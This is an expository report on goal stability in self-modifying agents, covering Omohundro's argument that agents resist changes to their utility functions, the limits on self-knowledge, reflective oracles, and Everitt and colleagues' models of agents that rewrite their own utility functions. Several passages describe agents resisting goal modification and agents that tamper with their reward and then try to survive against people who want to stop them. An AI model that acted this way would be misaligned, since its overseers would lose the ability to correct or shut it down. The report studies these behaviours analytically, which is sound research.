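# Whether an agent's utility function can be stably self-consistent when the agent models itself imperfectly

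## The question and the argument for keeping one's goals

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person or a chess program. The textbook agent acts only on the world around it, but some agents could also act on themselves. A program with access to its own code, for example, can change how it will make later choices, or even what its goals will be. It has to judge each change by its current goals and its current beliefs about how it works. If those beliefs are incomplete or mistaken, the agent may approve a change that prevents it from achieving its goals, or reject one that would have helped. The question is whether such an agent can keep its goals through a long series of changes, and how good its model of itself has to be.

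### Utility, policies and self-modification

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Take a chess robot whose utility is the number of games it wins. When the robot can't be sure what an action will lead to, it compares actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A ten-game match against a strong opponent, with a 30% chance of winning each game, has an expected utility of 3. Two games against a weak opponent, with a 90% chance of winning each, have an expected utility of 1.8, so the robot picks the ten-game match.

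The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009) gives the usual argument for why preferences should fit on a single numerical scale in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off by their own standards. Omohundro takes the expected utility theorem of economics to show more generally that an agent can lose resources and get nothing in return if it does not behave as if it maximized some expected utility. The seriousness of this risk depends on the agent's surroundings. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) notes that an agent with incoherent probabilities has little to lose if it never expects to meet a savvy bookmaker, and that it may save effort by staying incoherent. It is therefore safer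 to treat the utility function as an idealization than as something every capable agent must have.

Most interesting problems run over many steps, and for these the agent needs a policy, a rule that gives its next action for every possible history. (A history is the record of what the agent has done and perceived so far.) Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, score policies in a standard way. Each step $t$ brings a utility $u_t$ between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by a discount factor $\gamma$, also a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. The value of a policy is then

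$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_1 + \gamma u_2 + \gamma^2 u_3 + \dots\right]$$

where the expectation runs over the histories that the agent believes the policy would produce. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a utility of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35 today, and no policy can be worth more than 10 in total.

Self-modification is an action that changes the agent's own later policy or utility function. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, every action combines a move in the outside world with a choice of the policy or utility function to use at the next step, which can be the current one. Self-modification can be deliberate, as when a robot plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, or accidental, as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. Ordinary learning doesn't count, because a policy already specifies how to act after different experiences. A chess program that plays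 better after a thousand games may have followed the same policy throughout.

In this report, "successor" means the agent that acts after a self-modification, whether it is the same machine or a new one. "Self-model" means what the agent believes about its own code, utility function, reasoning and future choices.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems would come to protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a "drive", and means by it a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The word does not imply any felt urge. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

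1. The agent ranks its options by expected utility, which it works out with the utility function it has now.
2. Its options include changes to itself, and some of these would replace the utility function.
3. After a replacement, the successor will choose its actions by the new function.
4. A successor that pursues the present goal will usually achieve more of it than a successor that pursues some other goal.
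5. So, scored by the present function, keeping that function usually beats replacing it, and the agent keeps it.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies this to a chess robot like the one above. If someone tries to alter the robot's utility function so that it also values checkers, the robot will resist, because dividing its time between two games would mean playing less chess. Its successor would be satisfied playing checkers, but the robot decides using its current utility function, which gives that satisfaction no value.

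Step 1 is where people most often go wrong. If an agent maximizes utility, it might seem to have every reason to adopt a function that is trivially easy to satisfy, for example one that gives the top score to every outcome whatsoever. The robot would then have maximal utility for ever. But the robot has to compare the two futures before it makes the change, and it compares them by games won. A successor that is equally content with winning, losing and standing idle has no reason to win, so the change looks terrible. (An agent built to score each future by whatever function it will have at that time would reason differently, and Everitt and colleagues prove theorems about both kinds.)

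Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity and states it more cautiously. He argues that an agent is more likely to act on its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them, though other reasons can outweigh this one. He limits the argument to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. The argument is therefore consistent with a chess robot dropping the subgoal of mastering a particular opening as soon as it finds a better one.

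Step 4 is qualified by "usually", and Omohundro and Bostrom both list situations in which it fails, several of which involve other agents. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the observation that an agent may gain by adding a taste for retribution to its utility function, even when retaliating would leave it worse off, and letting its rivals see the change. This makes its threat credible and may prevent an attack. Bostrom describes an agent that adopts keeping its past commitments as a final goal so that others will risk making deals with it. An agent may also give up part of its goal under pressure. In Omohundro's example, the losing side in a war accepts a change that preserves some of its original goals, because if it were destroyed, none of them would have a defender. Goals about the agent's own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate, need separate treatment.

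The remaining exception is storage. A utility function takes up memory, so an agent may do better to delete a clause that will almost certainly never matter. Suppose such a clause takes up memory and computing time worth one won game to the robot. Suppose also that the robot puts the chance of the clause ever mattering at 1 in 1,000, and that 200 games' worth of utility will depend on it if it does. Deleting the clause then loses 0.2 of a game in expectation and saves 1, so the robot deletes it. If the true chance was 1 in 100, the expected loss was 2 games and the robot made a mistake.

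In all of these cases the agent still judges by its present utility function, as step 1 requires, and changing the function scores higher by that standard than keeping it. The argument therefore shows that agents of this kind change their goals only when the change looks good by the goals they already have, which is weaker than showing that they keep their goals. Whether a change looks good depends on the agent's beliefs, many of them about itself.

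### Where the argument relies on self-knowledge

Step 1 assumes that the agent can apply its own utility function to an imagined future, which requires having that function in some usable form. Steps 2 and 3 assume that it can tell which of its options would alter the function, and how. In step 4, the agent forecasts the behaviour of a successor that may be faster or cleverer than itself. The move to step 5 assumes that the agent can trust the reasoning that led to it.

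Omohundro was aware of much of this. In the talk he warns that a modification that subtly alters an agent's goals could make it behave very badly, by its present standards, for its whole future. Designers may also have left the goals implicit in an algorithm. Later versions of the agent will want to modify themselves too, and someone has to make the present goals explicit if those modifications are to serve them. He concludes that nearly every such system will have a strong drive to model itself carefully before it changes anything. His 2013 restatement adds that a complete redesign requires a precise model of the current design, especially of the utility function.

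This shows that an agent has good reason to want an accurate self-model, but not that it can get one. The proposal is also circular. If an agent turns a goal implicit in its algorithm into an explicit utility function and then acts on that function, it has modified itself. It has to decide whether the explicit version is faithful before it has an explicit version to check against. An error here would be hard to detect later, because the agent would then use the mistaken function to judge everything else, including proposals to correct it.

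### Self-consistent, stable, reliable

The literature has no settled terms for the ways such an agent can succeed or fail, so these are working definitions. A utility function is *self-consistent* if the agent would keep it because no available replacement scores better by that function and the agent's self-model. It is *stable* if every successor the agent would create still serves it. A judgement about a change is *reliable* if it matches the judgement that the change's true effects would support.

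A function can pass the first of these tests while the other two fail. Suppose the chess robot currently expects to win 100 games a year. It considers swapping its utility function for one about checkers, but estimates that the successor would win only 40 games of chess, so it rejects the swap. No other replacement function is available, so the current one is self-consistent. The robot then considers a software patch. According to its self-model, the patch would speed up its search for good moves, raise its wins to 120, and change nothing else, so the robot installs it. But a fault in the patch overwrites the utility function with one that counts games *played*. The successor maximizes that count by resigning each game after the first move, and so wins none. The original function was not stable, because the robot created a successor that no longer serves it. The robot's judgement was also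 unreliable, because it compared 100 wins with 120 when the true comparison was between 100 and zero.

An agent can check whether its utility function is self-consistent using only that function and its own beliefs, which may be false. Self-consistency is also separate from reliable judgment. A robot that mistakes a harmless patch for a dangerous one and refuses it has judged unreliably, but it keeps its utility function. An agent that adopts a taste for retribution to deter attackers may be judging correctly, but its original function was not self-consistent in that situation, because the replacement scored better by the original function's own standard.

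### Four ways to be wrong about oneself

A self-model can be wrong about the agent's utility function. Bostrom suggests that people often seem content to let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are, and he separates a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about their values. An artificial agent could be in the same position if its goals are implicit in its code. It can't determine its utility function just by watching its own behaviour. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in a setting without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, because one can be defined that assigns maximum utility to whatever the policy prescribes. The same behaviour is therefore compatible with more than one goal, and a proposed change may be good under one of those goals and bad under another.

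The agent can also be wrong about what a change to itself will do, as the robot was about its patch. Everitt and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the agent knows how its actions will modify it, and they call relaxing that assumption an important next step.

An agent that is right about both its utility function and the effects of a change may still mispredict what its later self will choose. Suppose the robot accepts an upgrade that weakens its play for a month and improves it only if the successor then spends another month studying endgames. If the successor doesn't study, accepting the upgrade was a mistake, even though the upgrade changed the code as the robot expected.

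Finally, the agent's reasoning may be unsound. A robot might demand a proof that a patch is safe before installing it, but a proof is only as reliable as the rules used to derive it, and the robot can check those rules only with its own reasoning. Mathematical logic strictly limits what such a check can establish.

The report first covers those limits on self-knowledge, then the formal version of Omohundro's argument, small errors in choosing among changes, and wrong predictions about one's future self. It next covers uncertainty about one's own utility function, goals that refer to the agent, and trust in a successor's reasoning, first by proof and then by probability. The last part assesses what the results support.

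## What an agent can know about itself

To vet a patch, a chess robot needs to know what software it is running now and what its present and patched versions would each do. A program's text is much easier to know than its behaviour. Any program can obtain its own text, but no general method can answer every question about what a program does by reading its text. Some correct predictions can also harm the agent that makes them.

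### Reading one's own code

The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that, for any task that takes a program's text as input, there is a program that carries out the task on its own text. This holds even though no program can contain its whole text as a quotation, since a program is always longer than any quotation inside it.

A program can construct its own text from a stored template with a blank in it. Suppose the template reads, "Let T be the text ____. Put a quoted copy of T into T's blank and call the result C. Now do the task with C." The programmer fills the blank with a quoted copy of the template itself. When the program runs, T is the template, so C is the template with its own quotation in the blank, which is letter for letter the running program.

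The same technique works for two programs at once. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses it to give two players access to each other's source code. So it is logically possible for an agent to know its own code, and for an agent and its successor to know each other's.

### Predicting what the code will do

Suppose someone offers the robot a predictor, a program that reads the text of any program and reports, always in finite time, whether that program will accept a draw. A programmer can build a second robot that obtains its own text, runs the predictor on it and does the opposite of what the predictor reports. The predictor is wrong about this second robot. The same construction works against any predictor, so no predictor is right about every program. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

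Ordinary competition produces the same difficulty as a robot built to be contrary. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's code. If the second player predicts that the first will choose heads, it chooses tails. But the first, predicting that, chooses tails as well, and so on. No pair of definite moves is compatible with both players predicting correctly. Simulation doesn't help, because each program would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. Fallenstein and colleagues cite the game theorist Ken Binmore, who concludes that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly only if it isn't also playing the game.

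The problem arises when a prediction can affect the act it predicts. Someone with a faster computer could simulate the contrary robot and learn what it will do, as long as the robot never sees the result. Many programs can also easily predict their own behavior. For example, a robot programmed to decline every draw can read its code and see that it will decline.

Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, extends the limit from single acts to behaviour in general. If a property depends only on how a program responds to its inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Suppose there were a test for whether a program plays legal chess. To find out whether a calculation ever finishes, we could write a program that runs the calculation and then plays legal chess. This program plays legal chess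 only if the calculation finishes, so we could use the test to find out whether it does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every calculation.

"Still serves my utility function" is a property of this kind, if one judges a successor by how it would act after each history. So the robot can't have a test that sorts all possible patches into safe and unsafe. But the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular patch is safe, so the robot could install only the patches it can verify. It would then turn down some good patches, which would make its judgement less reliable but would not by itself make it lose its utility function.

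There are also policies that an agent can't consider. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent picks its next policy by name, and the policies can't all serve as their own names. If they did, there would be at least as many histories as policies, because histories record which policies the agent has chosen. A policy has to specify an action for every history, so if there are $N$ policies and at least two possible actions after each history, $N$ would have to be at least $2^{N}$. That is impossible, because $2^{N}$ is always larger than $N$, even when $N$ is infinite.

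One can also directly describe a policy that has no name. After any history, it looks up the policy that the agent most recently chose by name, computes that policy's next action, and takes a different one. By the same diagonal argument as before, it differs from every named policy somewhere.

Everitt and colleagues suggest using computer programs as names for policies. This leaves out only the policies that no program computes, which a robot that runs on a computer couldn't have followed anyway, so the loss is mostly theoretical. Still, an agent can't compare its utility function with every possible replacement, which is a reason to define a self-consistent utility function by comparison with the *available* ones.

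### Measuring oneself from inside

Besides its code, an agent's memory, sensors and hardware state affect what it does. Physics sets a separate limit on what the agent can find out about them. Thomas Breuer proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they are deterministic.

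*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes this, in the classical case, to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom (independent quantities that can vary) than the whole system. Suppose the robot has three bits of memory and stands in a room with one light switch. The memory has 8 possible states, while the memory and the switch together have 16, so each memory state is compatible with two states of the whole. The robot can use one bit to record the switch's position, but that bit is informative only if the robot can rule out the 8 states in which the bit and the switch disagree.

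Breuer's theorem concerns only complete and exact knowledge of an agent's present state, so it doesn't show that the agent must be ignorant of any particular fact about itself. A robot can decide on a patch without knowing the charge on every transistor. It needs to know its utility function and what the patch does, which could both fit into a small part of its memory. The theorem does count against decision models in which the agent has a perfect description of a world that includes it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, describes a consequence for Bayesian learning, in which an agent starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts probability between them as evidence comes in. If the agent is too small to store the true description of its world, that description is not among its hypotheses, and many of the usual guarantees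 for Bayesian learning no longer apply.

Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, treats the outcome of an observation as a property of the observer and uses a diagonal argument to prove that no observer can perfectly observe his own state. A perfect observation must give the right answer whatever state the observed system is in, so an observer who always answers "yes" doesn't qualify, even when "yes" is correct. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) presents impossibility results for prediction that resemble Turing's and don't depend on the particular laws of physics. They imply that even in a classical universe without chaos, complete knowledge of the present would not always be enough to predict the future without error.

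### When knowing one's own act does harm

Self-knowledge can lead an agent to choose badly, as in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its very simple world, which pays out whichever note it takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

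Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0". *Embedded Agency* explains why the agent finds a proof of S if it searches for long enough, although one would expect it to find none.

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In formal logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, so the second half of S is true too.
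4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this much by going through steps 1 to 3 itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, which a later section explains, a proof of "if S is provable, then S is true" can be turned into a proof of S. So S is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

The second half of S is true only in the logician's sense, in which a conditional counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. It is false as a guide to action, because the agent would have received $10 by taking it. But the agent never takes the $10, so it never gets evidence against its belief. More time to think doesn't help either, since a long search causes the mistake.

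Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs have a related difficulty. The usual way to find the expected utility of taking the $10 is to consider only the cases where the agent takes it and divide by their total probability. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, that probability is zero and the expected utility is undefined.

The same thing could happen with self-modification, where the options are "keep my present utility function" and "install the replacement" instead of the two notes. An agent that reasons this way might prove that the replacement would win no games, only because it is not going to install it. It would then judge its utility function self-consistent on the basis of a worthless comparison.

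Several repairs only partly work. An agent could examine short proofs first. It would then find the obvious facts about the two notes and take the $10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and unlike genuine proofs, they don't get much longer when the world is harder to predict. Adding a little uncertainty often fails too. If an agent believes it will turn right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, it will associate turning right with being broken and keep turning left for a bad reason.

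The agent could instead occasionally try each option at random to learn what happens. In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (2018), a post he wrote with Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant objects that an agent that keeps exploring will sometimes take a step it can't reverse, such as shutting itself off. Trying out a new utility function at random seems like an especially clear case, because the successor would have no reason to switch back.

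Garrabrant thinks the "chicken rule" is a better place to start. Under this rule, an agent that proves it will do something does something else. The agent acts like the contrary robot, but here the behaviour prevents spurious proofs. If the agent's proof system is sound, it can never prove in advance which note the agent will take, so no such proof can lead to a spurious conditional. The agent can then prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10. The rule depends on the system drawing every consequence of what it has proved. A prover that misses some consequences might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5", and the longer statement is just as harmful but doesn't trigger the rule.

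### Odds on one's own choice

The chicken rule keeps an agent from being certain of its act. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended the stronger thesis that an agent has no credence in any of its options while it is deliberating. (A credence is a degree of belief, such as 70% confidence in rain.) Their thesis covers only the choice the agent is making now, so the agent may still have credences about what it will do next year or what someone else will do today.

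One argument for the thesis starts from a common way to measure a credence, which is to find the odds at which someone would bet. Suppose a man choosing between tea and coffee values the tea $1 more. A friend offers him a bet that wins $2 if he drinks coffee and loses $1 if he drinks tea. He should accept and drink the coffee, however likely he was to choose it before the offer, because the $2 gain outweighs his preference for tea. His acceptance therefore reflects what he wants rather than any credence about what he will do. A further argument is that such a credence would have no use, because he chooses by comparing how good the drinks are, without using the probability that he will pick either one.

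Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and concluded that deliberation and self-prediction are compatible. Alan Hájek went further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), defending such credences as rational. The betting argument does seem too weak to rule them out. If offering a bet changes the credence it was meant to measure, the bet measures it badly, but the agent may still have had a credence. Denying that he had one also undermines his credences about anything that depends on his choice. If the man has no credence that he will drink the coffee, it is hard to see how he can have one that there will be coffee left for his guests.

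The uselessness argument is stronger, at least for a single isolated choice. But an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself often has reason to ask what agents like it do, since its successor or a copy may face the same decision. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Bayesian agents credences about their own actions as well as about what they will perceive, so they have to resolve uncertainty about themselves as part of the world. Defining such agents doesn't settle what a credence is, but it suggests that self-prediction can be coherent if the diagonal argument can be blocked.

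### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to block it using a *reflective* oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it might be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle. An oracle that only reveals which ordinary programs eventually stop can't in general predict the programs that consult it, because they are no longer ordinary.

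Each query consists of a program $M$, which outputs 0 or 1 and may use random numbers, and a probability $p$. It asks, roughly, whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle $O$ has to satisfy two conditions:

$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 1$$

$$P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 0$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, either answer is acceptable, and the oracle may pick between them at random with any odds.

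That small freedom is enough to deal with the contrary robot. Suppose $M$ asks the oracle whether $M$ itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - q$. If $1 - q$ were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making $q = 1$ and $1 - q = 0$, a contradiction. If $1 - q$ were below one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, making $q = 0$ and $1 - q = 1$, also a contradiction. So $q$ must be $1/2$. The oracle then tosses a fair coin, and $M$ outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to randomize.

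The oracle's answers affect how programs behave, and the programs' behaviour determines which answers are acceptable. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this process, meaning a set of answering probabilities that remains acceptable given its own effects on the programs. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one exists that covers all queries about programs that are certain to finish.

An agent can use such an oracle to make decisions. In their example, it gets $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. Let utility be the payment divided by 20, so the actions are worth 1 and 0.75. The agent writes a small program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

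$$\frac{u(\text{action } 1) - u(\text{action } 0) + 1}{2} = \frac{0.75 - 1 + 1}{2} = 0.375$$

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. It isn't, so the oracle answers 0, and the agent takes action 0 and gets $20. With equal payments, $E$ would be a fair coin, and either answer would be fine. The agent never has to predict its act before choosing, because the oracle's answer is the act.

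This agent also avoids the five-and-ten problem, but for a different reason. To evaluate an action, it substitutes that action for its own decision in its model of the world and works out what follows. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a model in which such substitutions give the right results. Finding such a model is the hard part of the five-and-ten problem, and the oracle does not help with it.

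When two of these agents play Matching Pennies, each chooses heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In general there is a suitable oracle for every Nash equilibrium of a game, so there can be several correct ways to predict the same programs. Suppose two robots each win a dollar if they choose the same side of the road. Under one oracle both choose left, under another both choose right, and under a third they choose at random. A robot could therefore know both programs completely and still be unable to work out from them which side it will choose.

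However, no ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does. The first existence proof gave no method for constructing one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) then showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended this result from programs with two possible outputs to programs with any finite number of outputs.

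Wyeth and colleagues also applied a reflective oracle to an agent that is uncertain of its own strategy. This agent, called Self-AIXI, scores each action it could take now by predicting what it would perceive and do afterwards. It can learn to predict itself well only if its beliefs give some probability to the strategy it is following. Earlier work on Self-AIXI only assumed a set of strategies for which this holds, and Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to construct one. They don't prove that Self-AIXI eventually chooses as well as an agent that plans ahead, and they point out gaps in the earlier argument that it does. They also doubt that separate players would all share one oracle, as their results for games require, but they find it sensible for a single agent to use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment.

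Limit-computability is a weak guarantee for an agent that has to act by a deadline. The agent's guesses eventually come arbitrarily close to the truth, but it has no general way to tell how close they are at any given time. Suppose the chess robot spends an hour approximating an oracle to find out whether its patched version would keep playing to win, and its current guess is yes. Another hour of approximation might change the guess to no.

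## Agents that foresee the effects of changing their goals

An agent with none of these limits knows exactly what each change to itself would do and always picks the option that scores best. Everitt and colleagues prove that even this agent can ruin its chances of achieving its goals, depending on how it calculates the score. To avoid this, it must judge the future by its current utility function and take into account that changing itself will change how it acts.

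### Three ways to score a change

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action is a pair $a = (m, \pi')$, where $m$ is the agent's move in the outside world and $\pi'$ is the policy it uses at the next step. If the agent chooses a new utility function $u'$ instead of a policy, $\pi'$ is the best policy according to $u'$.

The agent can make any change it can name, at any step. Everitt and colleagues deliberately give it more freedom than most real machines have, because if an agent refrains from harmful changes when it could make any change, a more restricted agent should be safe too.

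The agent scores an action by adding the expected utility of the next step to the discounted value of everything after it. Let $h$ be the history so far, $h'$ the history one step later, $u$ the agent's current utility function and $\pi$ the policy it is evaluating. $V_{\pi}(h')$ is the value of the action that $\pi$ would take after $h'$.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each step by the utility function it will have by then:

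$$Q^{\text{he}}_{\pi}(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u'(h') + \gamma V^{\text{he}}_{\pi}(h')\right]$$

An *ignorant* agent scores every step by its current utility function, but it predicts its later actions as if it would go on following $\pi$ whatever it does to itself:

$$Q^{\text{ig}}_{\pi}(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(h') + \gamma V^{\text{ig}}_{\pi}(h')\right]$$

A *realistic* agent also scores every step by its current utility function, but it predicts that the policy it installs will choose its later actions:

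$$Q^{\text{re}}(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(h') + \gamma V^{\text{re}}_{\pi'}(h')\right]$$

The formulas for the ignorant and realistic agents differ only in the subscript on $V$, which is $\pi$ for the ignorant agent and $\pi'$ for the realistic one.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1.

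Some made-up numbers illustrate how the three agents would treat the command. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and let honest play earn a utility of 0.6 per step. A utility of 1 at every step is then worth $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$, and 0.6 at every step is worth 6. Suppose the agent can make a normal chess move in the same step as it types the command, so it still earns 0.6 for that step. Suppose also that its successor, which has no reason to play well, earns nothing by the old utility function.

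| Agent | Utility function it uses for the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of the change | Value of honest play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, the ignorant agent is indifferent between typing it and not, and the realistic agent refuses. Typing the command has a value of 0.6 for all three agents under the original utility function.

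### How hedonistic and ignorant agents fail

The chess example generalizes. A hedonistic agent that changes its utility function to "always 1" gets the highest value its own formula allows, $1/(1 - \gamma)$, whatever its history and whatever other actions it takes. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this change is always optimal for such an agent. An agent that keeps its original utility function can match this value only by earning the top score at every step.

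The agent's behavior afterwards is less clear. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, it tries only to survive so that it keeps receiving its inflated scores, and people could struggle to stop it. In milder cases it is indifferent to being shut down. The researchers don't work out when each case would occur.

Foreseeing the effects of a change would not stop a hedonistic agent from making it. The hedonistic formula above leaves out how a change affects the agent's later actions, but Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem also holds for a version that includes this. A chess robot using that version correctly predicts that its successor will stop trying to win, but makes the change anyway because the new utility function also assigns maximum utility to not trying.

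The ignorant agent has a different problem. Everitt and colleagues prove that it assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in the successor they install at one point, provided that neither the world nor the utility function responds to the change itself. The agent expects to go on following its original policy in either case, so it is indifferent between a harmless patch and one that wrecks its circuits.

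An agent can be ignorant in this sense and still have an accurate self-model. The robot might be able to say correctly how its patched version would play, but its formula for choosing actions never uses that information. To avoid this ignorance, an agent needs true beliefs about its successor and has to use them when it predicts its later actions.

Designers can easily build an ignorant agent by treating the agent as separate from the world it acts on. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, observe that AIXI assumes its future versions will choose actions that maximize expected utility. They contrast it with a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which future versions are just another part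 of the environment. An agent in this framework has to convince itself that its future versions will behave well, and it can assess a radical redesign with the same methods it uses to assess leaving its code alone.

### Would an agent with full insight choose an easier goal?

Some people think that a sufficiently self-aware agent would drop its goals. They argue that humans keep theirs partly because humans can't inspect or edit their own utility functions. A program that understood its code well enough to rewrite it from scratch could calculate how much utility each alternative function would give it and install the one that gives the most. The switch scores low under the old utility function and high under the new one, and on this view there is no special reason to judge it by the old one.

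An agent that ranks the alternatives by "how much utility each would give it" is already using the hedonistic formula, because it scores each future by the utility function it would have in that future. A realistic agent could do the same survey and learn that "always 1" would give its successor a score of 10, but it would still choose by its present function. With perfect insight, an agent can predict what each formula would output, but that doesn't give it a reason to switch formulas.

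The hedonistic ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. "Always 1" is the best choice only because the model caps utility at 1 per step. Without a cap, "always 1,000" would beat it, any larger constant would beat that, and no utility function would be best.

The argument is right about some agents, though. A designer might build a program that maximizes whatever function is stored at a certain place in its memory, instead of one particular function. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent built to optimize the utility of each moment as it comes has an incentive to modify itself. They see a risk of this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to choose actions that bring it reward.

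*Universal agents and utility functions* (Heinisch) compares three agents whose utility functions can change. The first scores the future by its present function and acts as if that function will stay the same. The second scores each moment by the function it will have at that moment, and the third scores everything by the function it will have at the end. Heinisch tested them on the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment from *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011). The agent can have maximum utility from now on if it agrees to become a "simpleton", a program that repeats one default action forever.

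Heinisch found that the agent using its final utility function always accepts the gambit. The agent that scores moment by moment accepts if the future gain outweighs the immediate loss. She thought the moment-by-moment agent was the most promising of the three and asked readers for objections. One reader objected that it would try to acquire big, easy utility functions. Another proposed a fourth, the realistic agent, which judges the future by its present utility function while knowing that it will choose by a different one later. The realistic agent rejects the gambit.

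The discussion under the post also includes a small game that distinguishes the three formulas. An agent sends two letters in turn, each either A or B. Between the two letters, a program replaces the agent's utility function, and the agent can't prevent this.

| Letters sent | Old utility function | New utility function |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
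| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An ignorant agent sends A, planning to send A again and score 10. By the second round it has the new utility function, so it sends B and scores −1 by the old one. A realistic agent foresees that it will send B in the second round either way. By the old function, starting with A would then score −1 and starting with B would score 1, so it starts with B. A hedonistic agent starts with A because it is aiming for the 10 that the new function gives for A followed by B. Foreseeing the effects of a change is therefore useful even to an agent that cannot control whether the change happens.

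A realistic agent would sometimes accept a deal like the Simpleton Gambit. *Simpleton Gambit*, a short entry on the LessWrong forum, describes a version in which the reward is larger than anything else the agent could obtain. If the reward is that large by the agent's present utility function, the agent should accept, even though it will never choose anything again. If it is wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little and can't recover. The chess robot might become a simpleton because someone falsely promised it 1,000 won games in return.

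### Why the realistic agent's successors stay on course

The main theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to an agent whose initial policy is optimal by the realistic formula. At every later step, whatever the agent has perceived, its current policy picks an action that is as good, by the original utility function, as the one its initial policy would have picked. This holds even if the agent has replaced its policy thousands of times.

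The proof is by induction, which establishes a claim for the first step and then shows that if the claim holds at one step, it holds at the next.

1. The initial policy chooses the first action. By assumption that policy is optimal, so the first action is the best available.
2. Now take any step at which the agent chooses the best available action. Part of that action is the choice of the next policy.
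3. Suppose that the next policy would act badly after some particular percept (something the agent might perceive). In the model, the agent gives every possible percept a probability above zero, so this flaw lowers the expected value of installing the policy.
4. The agent could have made the same move in the world and installed the initial policy instead. The initial policy acts at least as well after every percept, and better after the one where the other policy goes wrong. This alternative would have scored strictly higher, so the agent didn't choose the best available action after all, which contradicts step 2.
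5. The next policy therefore acts well after every percept, and the action it chooses at the next step is the best available. The argument then repeats from step 2.

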